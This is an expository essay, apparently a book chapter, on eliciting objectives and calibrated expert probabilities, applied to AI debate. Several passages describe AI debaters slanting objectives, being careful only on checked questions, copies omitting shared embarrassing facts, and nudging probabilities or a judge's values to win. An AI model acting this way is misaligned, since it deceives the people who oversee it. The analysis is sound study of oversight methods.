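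Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software for about an hour each to find out what the new company should aim for. Together they named 39 specific objectives, with each executive mentioning 14 on average. The managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted.

These figures probably overstate how many separate concerns people forget. The internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", so a student who thought only of job offers had not missed much. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate means from ends, because more knowledge may be a route to a higher salary for one student and worth having in itself for another. But they think students were too generous in claiming to have already thought of concerns on the list. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as a match for "helps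 me make good networking contacts". The experiments don't show that anyone made a worse choice because of what they had forgotten.

Thinking for longer did not solve the problem, but some kinds of prompting help. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were shown categories to think about. Challenging people to do better also worked if they were warned that important objectives were missing.

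### Where the chain stops

Keeney and McDaniels (1992), in *Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro*, applied these ideas to a whole organisation, the public utility that supplies most of British Columbia's electricity. They asked three people for the strategic objectives that should guide all the company's major decisions. Three is a small number, given how much each Seagate executive left out. They arranged the answers in a hierarchy. In a hierarchy of fundamental objectives, the lower ones are parts of the higher ones, and causal claims belong in a separate network that connects means to ends. Keeney and McDaniels then chose attributes and elicited a utility function to illustrate the trade-offs, and they report that senior planners used the results on a range of strategic questions.

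BC Hydro later had to choose among four ways of making its electricity supply more reliable. Such a decision needs much narrower objectives than those of the whole company. *Evaluating Improvements in Electric Utility Reliability at British Columbia Hydro* describes how senior planners and two vice presidents supplied the value judgments, which the analysts expressed as equivalent costs. The information about outages came from service records and the company's technical specialists.

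How narrow an objective should be depends on what the decision maker can do. Keeney's example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which might try to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm to their health. Each is a reason for caring about the one before. He recommends stopping at an objective that the options affect and that the decision maker has no important way to affect outside this decision. Quality of life is too broad an objective for choosing dinner, because most ways to improve it have nothing to do with dinner. An agency that can only regulate exhaust pipes might stop at emissions, but one that can also warn people to stay indoors should go on at least to exposure.

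Keeney argues that objectives are fundamental only relative to a decision, so the test may identify as one agency's end what another agency treats as a means. That is usually enough for choosing among a given set of options, but stopping there can hide a factual question. For example, an agency can choose between two equally expensive exhaust filters by comparing only their emissions. If one filter costs more, the agency has to decide how much to pay to avoid a tonne of emissions, and that depends on how much illness a tonne causes.

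An analyst may also treat something as only a means to an end when people value it for itself. A public hearing can improve a decision because residents may tell officials things they didn't know. But a resident may also want the hearing for its own sake. To find out, the analyst can ask whether she would still want it if nothing she said would change the result. If she would, having a say is one of her fundamental objectives, and it should get its own weight, based on what the hearing is worth to her apart from any improvement in the decision.

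Keeney's definition of values allows for this, as it includes ethical principles that people must uphold, such as not exploiting the misfortune of others. Similarly, an engineer at the AI company might not want her own model to help a murderer, even if he could easily have used another model, and nothing in Ana's table is relevant to that preference.

### When a debater draws the chain

Before an AI debate, an analyst could apply the same test to each value premise in the debaters' opening statements. If a debater says that the government must keep model weights closed, the judge says whether that matters to her, and why. The debaters argue about the causal claims in her answer, and she decides how much the ends she named matter.

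If the debaters draw the chain themselves, they can slant it in their favor, although they probably know more than the judge about what leads to what. A debater that wants the weights closed can stop at "national security" and present it as something everyone simply values, so that nobody examines the claims in Ana's table. It can include the links from closed weights to fewer attacks and leave out the ones to higher prices and slower vaccine research. It can also list national security, public safety and keeping weights closed as three separate objectives, and so count the same deaths three times.

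A debater can also follow the chain of reasons too far. It might tell the resident that she wants a hearing only because hearings improve decisions, and then show her good evidence that they don't. If she accepts this account of her reasons, she will give up something she wanted for its own sake, while appearing only to have corrected a factual mistake. So the judge should answer "why is that important?" herself, preferably before she hears any arguments.

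The judge's own list of objectives will probably be incomplete, but the debaters could suggest what is missing. The students in Bond and colleagues' experiments ticked about half of the objectives on the master lists and rated the ones they had missed as nearly as important as their own. This suggests a judge would find a debater's suggestions useful, but also that whoever writes the list strongly influences what she considers. The opposing debater has an incentive to add objectives that favour its own side and to point out any double counting. Neither debater has much reason to mention an objective on which both proposals do badly.

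## Weighting experts by how well they have judged

A judge who has separated her ends from her predictions still needs probabilities for the predictions, and she usually has to get them from people or systems with more knowledge than she has. Some of these sources will be much better than others at assessing the limits of their own knowledge. An analyst can identify the better ones by also asking them all questions whose answers can be checked.

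### Asking for a probability

The analyst starts by defining the quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle measure it. For example, the analyst would replace "Will driverless taxis be safe?" with "How many people will driverless taxis injure per million kilometres in this city in their first year?" *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends describing a thought experiment, a measurement that would settle the question if it were practical.

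The analyst then asks the expert for her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the value that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. She gives the true answer a 5% chance of being below her 5th percentile and a 5% chance of being above her 95th. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten will fall outside her range. A single "best guess" could mean the median, the average or the most likely value. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave a lowest plausible, a highest plausible and a best estimate for the price change of each kind of food. The facilitator told them that the best estimate need not be in the middle, and took their answers confidentially so that they would not influence one another.

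Anchoring can distort these answers. People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, so an expert who gives her median first may get the other two percentiles by adding and subtracting a little. Many analysts therefore ask for the extremes first, and ask her to imagine how the answer could be more extreme still. A related fault is overconfidence, or giving ranges that are too narrow. Analysts can detect it only from a series of answers. In 49 studies conducted since 2006, Cooke and his colleagues found that about three-quarters of 530 experts failed a statistical test of whether their percentiles were accurate.

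### Rewarding honest probabilities

When the question is whether something will happen, an analyst can score the answer with the Brier score, (q − o)². Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an expert believes that the probability is p, the score she expects is

p·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q² = (q − p)² + p·(1 − p)

Dora can't change the second term, so she does best by making the first term zero, which she does by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the taxis have a 40% chance of being safer, she expects a score of 0.24 for reporting 40% and a worse score, 0.49, for reporting 90%. A scoring rule is called proper if people expect their best score when they report their real beliefs.

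An honest forecaster can still forecast badly, and scoring rules differ in what they count as bad. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) compares two hypothetical forecasters, who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, 100 at 5%, 100 at 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as she predicted. For the second, it rains on 1 of the 100 days at each probability below 50%, and on 99 of the 100 days at each probability above 50%. The second forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.18 compared with 0.34, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

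Nane and Cooke count this against the Brier score. The second forecaster nearly always puts rain on the right side of 50%, which is a possible defence of the score, but his forecasts would mislead a council that acts on any probability above 35%. It would act on all of his 45% forecasts and be wrong 99 times out of 100. The 35% comes from the council's value weights, which the forecaster doesn't know and shouldn't have to know. For people with different thresholds to use his numbers, the numbers have to be calibrated, meaning that events he calls 45% likely happen about 45% of the time.

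### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for weighting experts by their record, which he called the classical model. It scores experts' calibration separately from how much their answers narrow the range of likely values. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

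The experts first answer seed questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon know. For example, a panel on food poisoning had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

Each expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pₖ, and the shares that the analyst actually observes over N seed questions sₖ. The calibration score is

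C = P( χ² ≥ 2N · Σ sₖ·ln(sₖ/pₖ) )

The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, and χ² (with three degrees of freedom) describes how much they would differ by chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range for each question, usually just wide enough to hold every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that range taken up by an expert's k-th interval, her information score is

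I = Σ pₖ·ln(pₖ/rₖ)

averaged over the seed questions. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole background range earns 0.

Experts whose C is below a cutoff get no weight, and each of the others gets a weight proportional to her C × I. To choose the cutoff, the analyst scores the combined forecast on the seeds as if it came from one more expert, and picks the value that gives it the highest C × I.

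Suppose the council deciding on driverless taxis consults two experts, Faye and Gus. They answer ten seed questions about taxis in other cities. The true answers are all percentages, so the analyst uses 0 to 100 as the background range. Faye's percentiles are typically 20, 50 and 80, while Gus's are 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expected | Faye | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
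| Between the 5th and the 50th | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and the 95th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score C | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score I | | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| C × I | | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| Weight, if the cutoff keeps both | | 91% | 9% |

Gus's answers are five times as informative as Faye's, but half of the true answers fell outside his ranges. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they nearly always determine the result.

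Suppose that Faye gives the taxis a 55% chance of being safer than human drivers in this city and Gus gives them 20%. The combined probability is 37.5% with equal weights and 52% with performance weights. A council with a weight of 0.9 on injuries permits the taxis if the chance is above 49%, so it would permit them with performance weights but not with equal weights. If just one of the three seed answers above Gus's 95th percentile had fallen just below it, his performance weight would have been 43% and the combined probability 40%, and the council would not have permitted the taxis.

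The analyst has to average the experts' whole probability distributions here, not their percentiles. If one expert is nearly sure a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is nearly sure it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both think is almost impossible. On the salmonella question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. Averaging more best guesses may not help either. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme errors are common enough in experts' single-number forecasts to keep an average from stabilizing.

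### Do the weights work on new questions?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. It may not always do so. An expert who got all ten answers inside her ranges, five on each side of her medians, would have a calibration score of 0.55, which is lower than Faye's. By deliberately missing one, she could raise it to 0.68. Cooke replies that the score is proper over a long series of questions, though not for each one. This guarantee is weaker, and ten questions is a short series.

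Clemen also asked how well the weights perform on questions not used to set them. Cooke and Louis Goossens had just published results from 45 studies, in which performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, using the model's own score. Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

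In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reply that this test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads half the time. On the full record they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test always gives more weight to the expert who gave the missing result a lower probability. Colson and Cooke prefer to hold out several questions at once, as Justin Eggstaff and colleagues did in 2014 when they tried every way of dividing the seeds into two groups.

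| Test | Studies | Seeds held out | Performance weights did better | Typical ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 | Not given |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 | 1.63 |

The last column compares the C × I of the two combined forecasts. The 49 studies include the 33. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result like 26 out of 33 would have a probability of about 0.001. However, Cooke took part in much of this research, and two analyses by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng were less favourable. They found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the work to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

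The advantage also comes from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. In the 49 studies, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss small compared with the information gained, though a judge who mainly feared false confidence might disagree.

They also report the distance between the combined median and the true answer, which the model was not designed to reduce. Averaging the experts' medians produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. The ratio of these figures implies that equal weighting produced errors about 13% larger than performance weighting. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from asking experts for ranges and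 combining their full distributions, which requires no seed questions.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts who score well are just lucky. For each of the 49 panels, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, two or three of the real panels should have an average calibration score above those of 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. They estimate that luck might be the whole explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

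Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected in 2015 that ten seed questions are far too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Nane and Cooke accept that a short test detects only large differences, but say that differences are usually large. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions can therefore identify a very poor expert, but they are less reliable for choosing between two decent ones.

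Ten questions may count as fewer if their answers have a common cause. A wet winter could raise injury rates in every city and surprise Gus several times for one reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three studies that repeated similar seed questions across regions and years, and estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Faye and Gus's ten questions counted as only five, Gus's weight would rise from 9% to 47%, and the council would vote to wait. Real panels are usually less sensitive. When Calleo halved the effective number of seed questions in 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved in 44% of them, but the top expert changed in only 9%.

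Calleo's simulations also cast doubt on the cutoff. Without it, weights proportional to C × I reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Adding the usual cutoff put almost all the weight on one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. Nane and Cooke likewise found that combinations based on a different accuracy score could compete with the classical model. The evidence therefore supports keeping a record of experts' performance more strongly than it supports any particular formula.

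### What a debater's record would earn it

Suppose Faye and Gus are AI debaters arguing for and against the taxis. Their seed questions could be about injury rates and passenger numbers that other cities will publish next month. Each debater would give its three percentiles for every figure, and the analyst would score them when the figures came out. The judge would then use the resulting weights to combine their forecasts for her own city.

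A good record should count only for claims the judge has to take on trust. If Gus finds an arithmetic mistake in Faye's accident figures, the judge can check it herself, so Gus's poor calibration doesn't matter. A debater that is well calibrated on questions where it has nothing to gain may stop being so when a particular number would help it win.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used seed questions to weight seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models gave a probability for each possible answer to multiple-choice exam questions. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seeds, and models that had put more probability on the right answers to these got more weight. This method replaces Cooke's two scores with a single one that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.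 On MMLU-Pro, the harder of two sets of questions, the weighted forecast chose the right answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. Weighting also improved the Brier score from 0.277 to 0.231.

The best single model did just as well as the weighted combination, so most of the benefit probably came from identifying that model. This is still useful because models that all sound confident can have very different records. GPT-5.4 gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on only 3%. Newer models have since replaced both, and exam questions are very different from policy forecasts, where nobody yet knows the answer.

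In another experiment, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. The combined forecast got 84.7% of the economics questions right when each expert had one weight for all subjects, and 88.9% when the weights were based on economics seed questions alone. A debater's record on general knowledge could similarly hide a weakness in the field under dispute.

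Closely related seed questions may not exist for a policy that nobody has tried. The study of Brexit and food prices used past price changes as its seeds, but an expert could know how prices had moved in ordinary years without understanding how leaving the European Union would affect them. The validation studies can't settle how much this matters. They test weights from some seed questions on other seed questions, because the true answers to the questions that the panels met to discuss seldom become known. Nane and Cooke's data also show that an expert with a good average can still be badly wrong on the question of interest. In a study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within experts' ranges, and differences between experts explained less than 2%.

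A language model may have met the answer to a seed question in its training data, in which case its score measures memory instead of judgment. Questions about figures that nobody has published yet avoid this. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and be careful only then, which is harder to prevent. The analyst could make this less likely by putting seed questions into ordinary debates in the same form as other claims, and by scoring any claims from past debates that have since been settled. But a capable model can probably tell that someone will check next month's injury rate and that nobody will check the effect of the taxis over twenty years. If it is careful only with claims that will be checked, its record would be no guide to its long-range claims, which are often the ones that a judge most needs help with.

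**Copies that share their errors.** The two sides of a debate may be copies of one model. Copies would have nearly the same record and make the same mistakes, so a second copy's agreement would add almost no information. Even among human experts, Cooke (2025) finds in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement doesn't predict how well a panel performs. A weighting formula that treats each copy as a separate expert can also give the copies far too much weight. Ten copies of Gus, each with his small C × I of 0.016, would together outweigh Faye, although they know no more than he does. An analyst should therefore give one weight to each model, however many copies take part.

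Two copies of an AI model that share a false belief about driverless taxis also have no reason to challenge it in a debate. Checking their answers to the seed questions against published injury figures could still expose the error, but only if one of those questions happens to depend on that belief.

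## Probabilities from people with a stake in the decision

An expert's record on seed questions shows how well she judges uncertainty when nothing depends on her answers. But she may have a large stake in the council's vote on driverless taxis, perhaps because she works for the taxi company or the bus drivers' union. She may then shade her probability to favour the result she wants, even if she was well calibrated on the seed questions.

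### Why training doesn't help

In the 1970s, decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute interviewed experts about uncertain quantities, using methods described in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975). The group's later handbook for interviewers, *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), defines a bias as a gap between a person's answers and what she knows. A cognitive bias comes from how she processes information, as when she relies on the latest report because it is the easiest to remember. A motivational bias comes from what she expects to gain or lose by her answer.

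The manual gives the example of a project manager who overstates how well a new project will perform to protect its funding. A sales manager may forecast low because his superiors will treat the forecast as a commitment and he wants to beat it. Other experts hide their uncertainty because people in their position are expected to know the answer.

Motivational bias can be unconscious. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, point out that people underestimate how long software projects will take even when nobody is pressing them for an early date. They classify some cognitive biases as easy for analysts to correct, but all motivational biases as hard to correct.

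Training in probability can help an overconfident expert because she wants her ranges to be accurate. It might also help the sales manager predict next year's sales, but he would still lower the estimate before giving it to his boss. The Stanford analysts therefore began an interview by openly discussing what the expert might gain or lose. They told him that a probability distribution was not a promise, and drew his attention to factors outside his control, such as what competitors might do. This may ease a fear of blame if his boss takes the same view, but it gives the project manager no reason to risk his funding by giving an honest estimate.

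Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend hypothetical bets. Once an expert has given a median, the analyst asks whether she would rather bet on the true value being above or below it. Most experts prefer one side, and the analyst can then easily persuade them to move the median. This can reveal a bias the expert hadn't noticed, but an expert who is misreporting on purpose can say she has no preference.

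### What a lie costs

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards people for reporting what they believe, if the score is all they care about. Suppose Faye argues for the taxis but privately thinks they have only a 30% chance of being safer than human drivers. The council puts a weight of 0.8 on injuries, so it will permit the taxis if it thinks the chance is above 35%. An honest report gives Faye an expected Brier score of 0.21. If she reports 36%, her expected score gets worse by 0.06², or 0.0036, and the council permits the taxis.

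If the council pays her £1,000 minus £1,000 times her score, the lie costs her £3.60 on average. She will lie if permission is worth more than that to her. To deter the same lie from someone with £1 million at stake, the council would have to multiply the score by about £278 million.

The penalty for a lie grows with the square of the distance between Faye's belief and her report. Had she believed 5%, the penalty for reporting 36% would have been about 27 times as large. Smaller lies also do less harm, because the council is nearly indifferent when the true probability is close to its threshold. If the council multiplied the score by 100 times Faye's stake, she would lie only when her belief was within ten percentage points of the threshold. The council would then lose at most 0.08 on its utility scale from 0 to 1.

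Gus, who argues against the taxis, risks even less by lying. Suppose he thinks the probability is 45% but reports 30%. If the council trusts him, it waits, no taxis run, and nobody finds out whether they would have been safer, so his forecast is never scored.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out how to pay experts with a stake in a decision so that they benefit from being honest, provided the outcome is visible whatever the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and might get a small kickback if she rents it. Boutilier proved that honesty is the forecaster's best policy only if his pay is a proper score minus whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. If renting the hall is worth £50 to him, she has to deduct £50 from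 his pay whenever she rents it.

So the mayor needs to know how much the forecaster has at stake. If she knows it only to within a £20 range, and deducts the midpoint whenever she rents the hall, he may still gain up to £10 by misreporting. He might also refuse to forecast on these terms unless the basic payment is generous.

### Experts who thought they were working for one side

In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so a difference between the prosecution's experts and the defence's may only reflect how they were chosen. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out this explanation by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and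 others into believing they were working for the defence.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the elaborate deception. The experts trained for two days on two standard tools for assessing whether a sex offender is likely to offend again. A few weeks later they returned to score four offenders from real records, for $400. Before scoring, each met an actor posing as a lawyer, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.

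Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The effect was stronger on the tool that left more to the expert's judgment. The experts had been trained on these tools only weeks earlier, and they had far less at stake than a taxi company would.

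Bias can also affect which evidence an expert emphasises without changing her numbers. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 159 people with some training in legal psychology received a summary of a child abuse case. Each was told that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the prosecution did. Having half of the participants compare rival explanations systematically in a table made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies of similar assessments that used slanted letters from the hiring side, only one of which produced the effect.

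### Forecasts by people who want to build something

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build. The projects were worth $90 billion in total. Most of them (86%) cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Railways overran by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%.

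Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that most of this was lying. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates and become smaller with experience, but the researchers found no improvement in accuracy over 70 years. They also consider it implausible that a whole profession could stay sincerely optimistic for so long. They cite interviews by Martin Wachs in which American planners, engineers and economists admitted they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers to please a local politician.

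The figures alone can't establish this, because honest errors can also produce overruns. Suppose ten cities submit honest estimates for similar railways, some too high by chance and some too low, and the government funds the three that look cheapest. Those three will usually cost more than their estimates, and this will keep happening as long as estimates are uncertain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they haven't given final proof, which would require questioning many more forecasters about their intentions. In a later overview, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg still expects political bias to dominate in big projects but thinks cognitive bias is probably present too.

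Someone who has to use a forecast needs to know the direction of its bias more than the cause. A council that knows railways overrun their estimates by 45% on average can add 45% to the next estimate without deciding whether the engineers lied. The correction stops working once promoters expect it and lower their estimates to compensate.

### Changing who answers, or what they know

The simplest remedy is to ask people with nothing to gain, but the people who know most about driverless taxis tend to work for the companies that make them or for businesses that compete with them. Public bodies can have stakes too, as the US Energy Department did in the nuclear waste sites it was comparing. Even independent experts may not be a neutral sample of their profession. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists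 in places with the death penalty. The 42 who would refuse to assess a defendant in a capital case for anyone, including the court, opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any side.

Another option is to hear one expert from each side, and Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view. Averaging the experts' probabilities cancels their errors only if the errors are equally large, and nobody can assume they are. In Neal's survey, for example, 18 psychologists would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Averaging also gives each expert a reason to exaggerate. If Faye says 100% and Gus says 0%, the average is 50% whatever the evidence shows, and a council with a threshold of 35% will always permit the taxis.

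Breaking a quantity into parts helps when there are records for some of the parts. Suppose the taxis will be safer only if four things go right, such as the software coping with snow and other drivers getting used to it. Faye thinks each has a 74% chance if the ones before it go right, so she gives all four a 30% chance. The council can check her figure for snow against tests in other cities. But if she reports 77.5% for each part, the combined chance rises to 36%, and a reader is less likely to question four small exaggerations than one larger one.

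The council could also keep its threshold secret. Boutilier notes that this weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it. Suppose permission is worth £60 to Faye and the council pays her by the same £1,000 formula. If she knows the threshold, she will lie whenever her belief falls short of it by less than about 24 percentage points. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60%, she does best by adding five points to whatever she believes. Secrecy therefore replaces occasional large lies with a small one every time. It is also hard to maintain when decisions are made in public, because a council that explains how much weight it gives to injuries also tells Faye roughly where the threshold is.

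### Decision markets

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, a decision market has a separate market for each option, which forecasts what would happen if the decision maker chose it, and a rule for choosing an option based on these forecasts. The natural rule is to choose the option with the best forecast, but this rule doesn't always reward traders for forecasting honestly.

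Suppose the council will license either Apex or Borough, whichever has the higher market probability of being safer than human drivers. The market gives Apex 50% and Borough 40%, and pays traders for any improvement they make in the Brier score. One trader, who doesn't care which company wins, agrees about Apex but thinks Borough's chance is 48%. If she moves Borough's price to 48%, the council still chooses Apex, cancels all bets on Borough and pays her nothing. If she misstates her belief and moves the price to 51%, the council chooses Borough. She then expects a profit of 0.08² − 0.03² = 0.0055, and the city gets the company she considers worse.

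Yiling Chen and colleagues published a theorem in 2011 on how to prevent this. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates it, such a market strictly rewards honesty if and only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the council promises to pick the lower-rated company 1% of the time, and to multiply payments on that company by 100 when it does. The trader now expects 0.0064 from an honest report and 0.0055 from the exaggerated one. The 2021 paper adds that if people report simultaneously, without seeing each other's forecasts, their uncertainty about the decision can replace randomness under certain conditions.

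*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a decision maker who randomizes must sometimes take an option with a worse forecast. Doing so less often makes the payments more variable and increases the largest possible loss. A city could perhaps accept a 1% chance of licensing the second-best taxi company to keep its forecasters honest, but a government would find it much harder to accept a 1% chance of publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model, because it could never take the weights back.

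Randomness also doesn't solve the problem of forecasters who have an outside stake in the decision. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) observes that research on decision markets usually assumes forecasters don't mind which option is chosen. But a shareholder in Borough would accept a worse score to raise the company's chance of a licence from 1% to 99%.

### When the rules create the stake

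In an AI debate, the protocol gives each debater a stake in the decision. A model with no prior stake in whether taxis are permitted gains one when its training rewards it for persuading the judge to permit them. The designer knows exactly how large this reward is, which is the information Boutilier's payment requires. But deducting the reward would remove the debaters' incentive to argue.

Irving and colleagues rely instead on the two sides having opposed stakes. If Faye says 36% when the evidence supports only 30%, Gus can win by showing where she went wrong. This is better than averaging two experts' estimates because the judge hears reasons for rejecting a number.

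A mathematical result supports this view. It comes from a form of debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2024. Debater A claims that a long computation, which may consult human judgment along the way, would probably answer yes. A goes through the computation step by step, giving a probability for each step's outcome, and the outcome is then drawn at random using that probability. Debater B can stop at any step and challenge A's probability, and the judge then checks that one step by sampling. If A's claim is true, A has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time, whatever B does. The result assumes that small errors in single steps don't change the final answer much.

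It also assumes that the judge can settle whichever step B disputes. Nobody can rerun the same city a thousand times to count how often the taxis turn out safer. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 25% to 40%, Gus can't prove that Faye's 36% is a lie. The debaters' interests also conflict only over who wins. If two models from one company debated how strictly to regulate that company, both might have an incentive to leave out the same embarrassing fact.

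Debaters have some freedom even when the judge can check every step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater can choose evidence that hints that neglected maintenance was the cause, even though nobody asked about the cause.

Their theorems concern the step-by-step debate. Debater A knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question and shifts all its probabilities by a small amount Δ, up if the answer is yes and down if it is no. The debate has T steps, and d is a number, at least 150, that grows with how sensitive the final answer is to errors. If Δ is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes, which is roughly what an honest debater would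 achieve. Meanwhile, if no step is nearly certain either way, the information that the transcript carries about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript reveals a substantial share of the answer.

When d is 150, the largest shift the first result covers is only about 0.04 percentage points, and Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million steps. A debate between people would never last that long, though a very large AI computation might.

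As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also propose letting B complain that A's recent probabilities have all leaned the same way. If the judge checks the last W steps together, a debater that shifts its probabilities by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest one still wins at least 3 times in 5. The judge must check 256 steps to catch a shift of 1/(16d), and smaller shifts require checking more steps, which is more work. The council might catch Faye's four small exaggerations the same way, by comparing many of her past estimates with the results and looking for a consistent lean.

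The theorems show that a debater can pass on extra information without losing, but not that a judge would draw a false conclusion from it. In their model, the hidden signal is true. However, Holland and colleagues cite separate work by Jinwei Hu and others in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on direct falsehoods.

A debater in the taxi debate could try something similar with the judge's values. Suppose Gus accepts that the taxis have a 40% chance of being safer, but supports his case with accurate accounts of children injured by driverless cars. If these accounts lead the judge to raise her weight on injuries from 0.8 to 0.9, her threshold rises from 35% to 49%, and Gus wins without misreporting any probability.

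## How value weights are elicited and how they can be shifted

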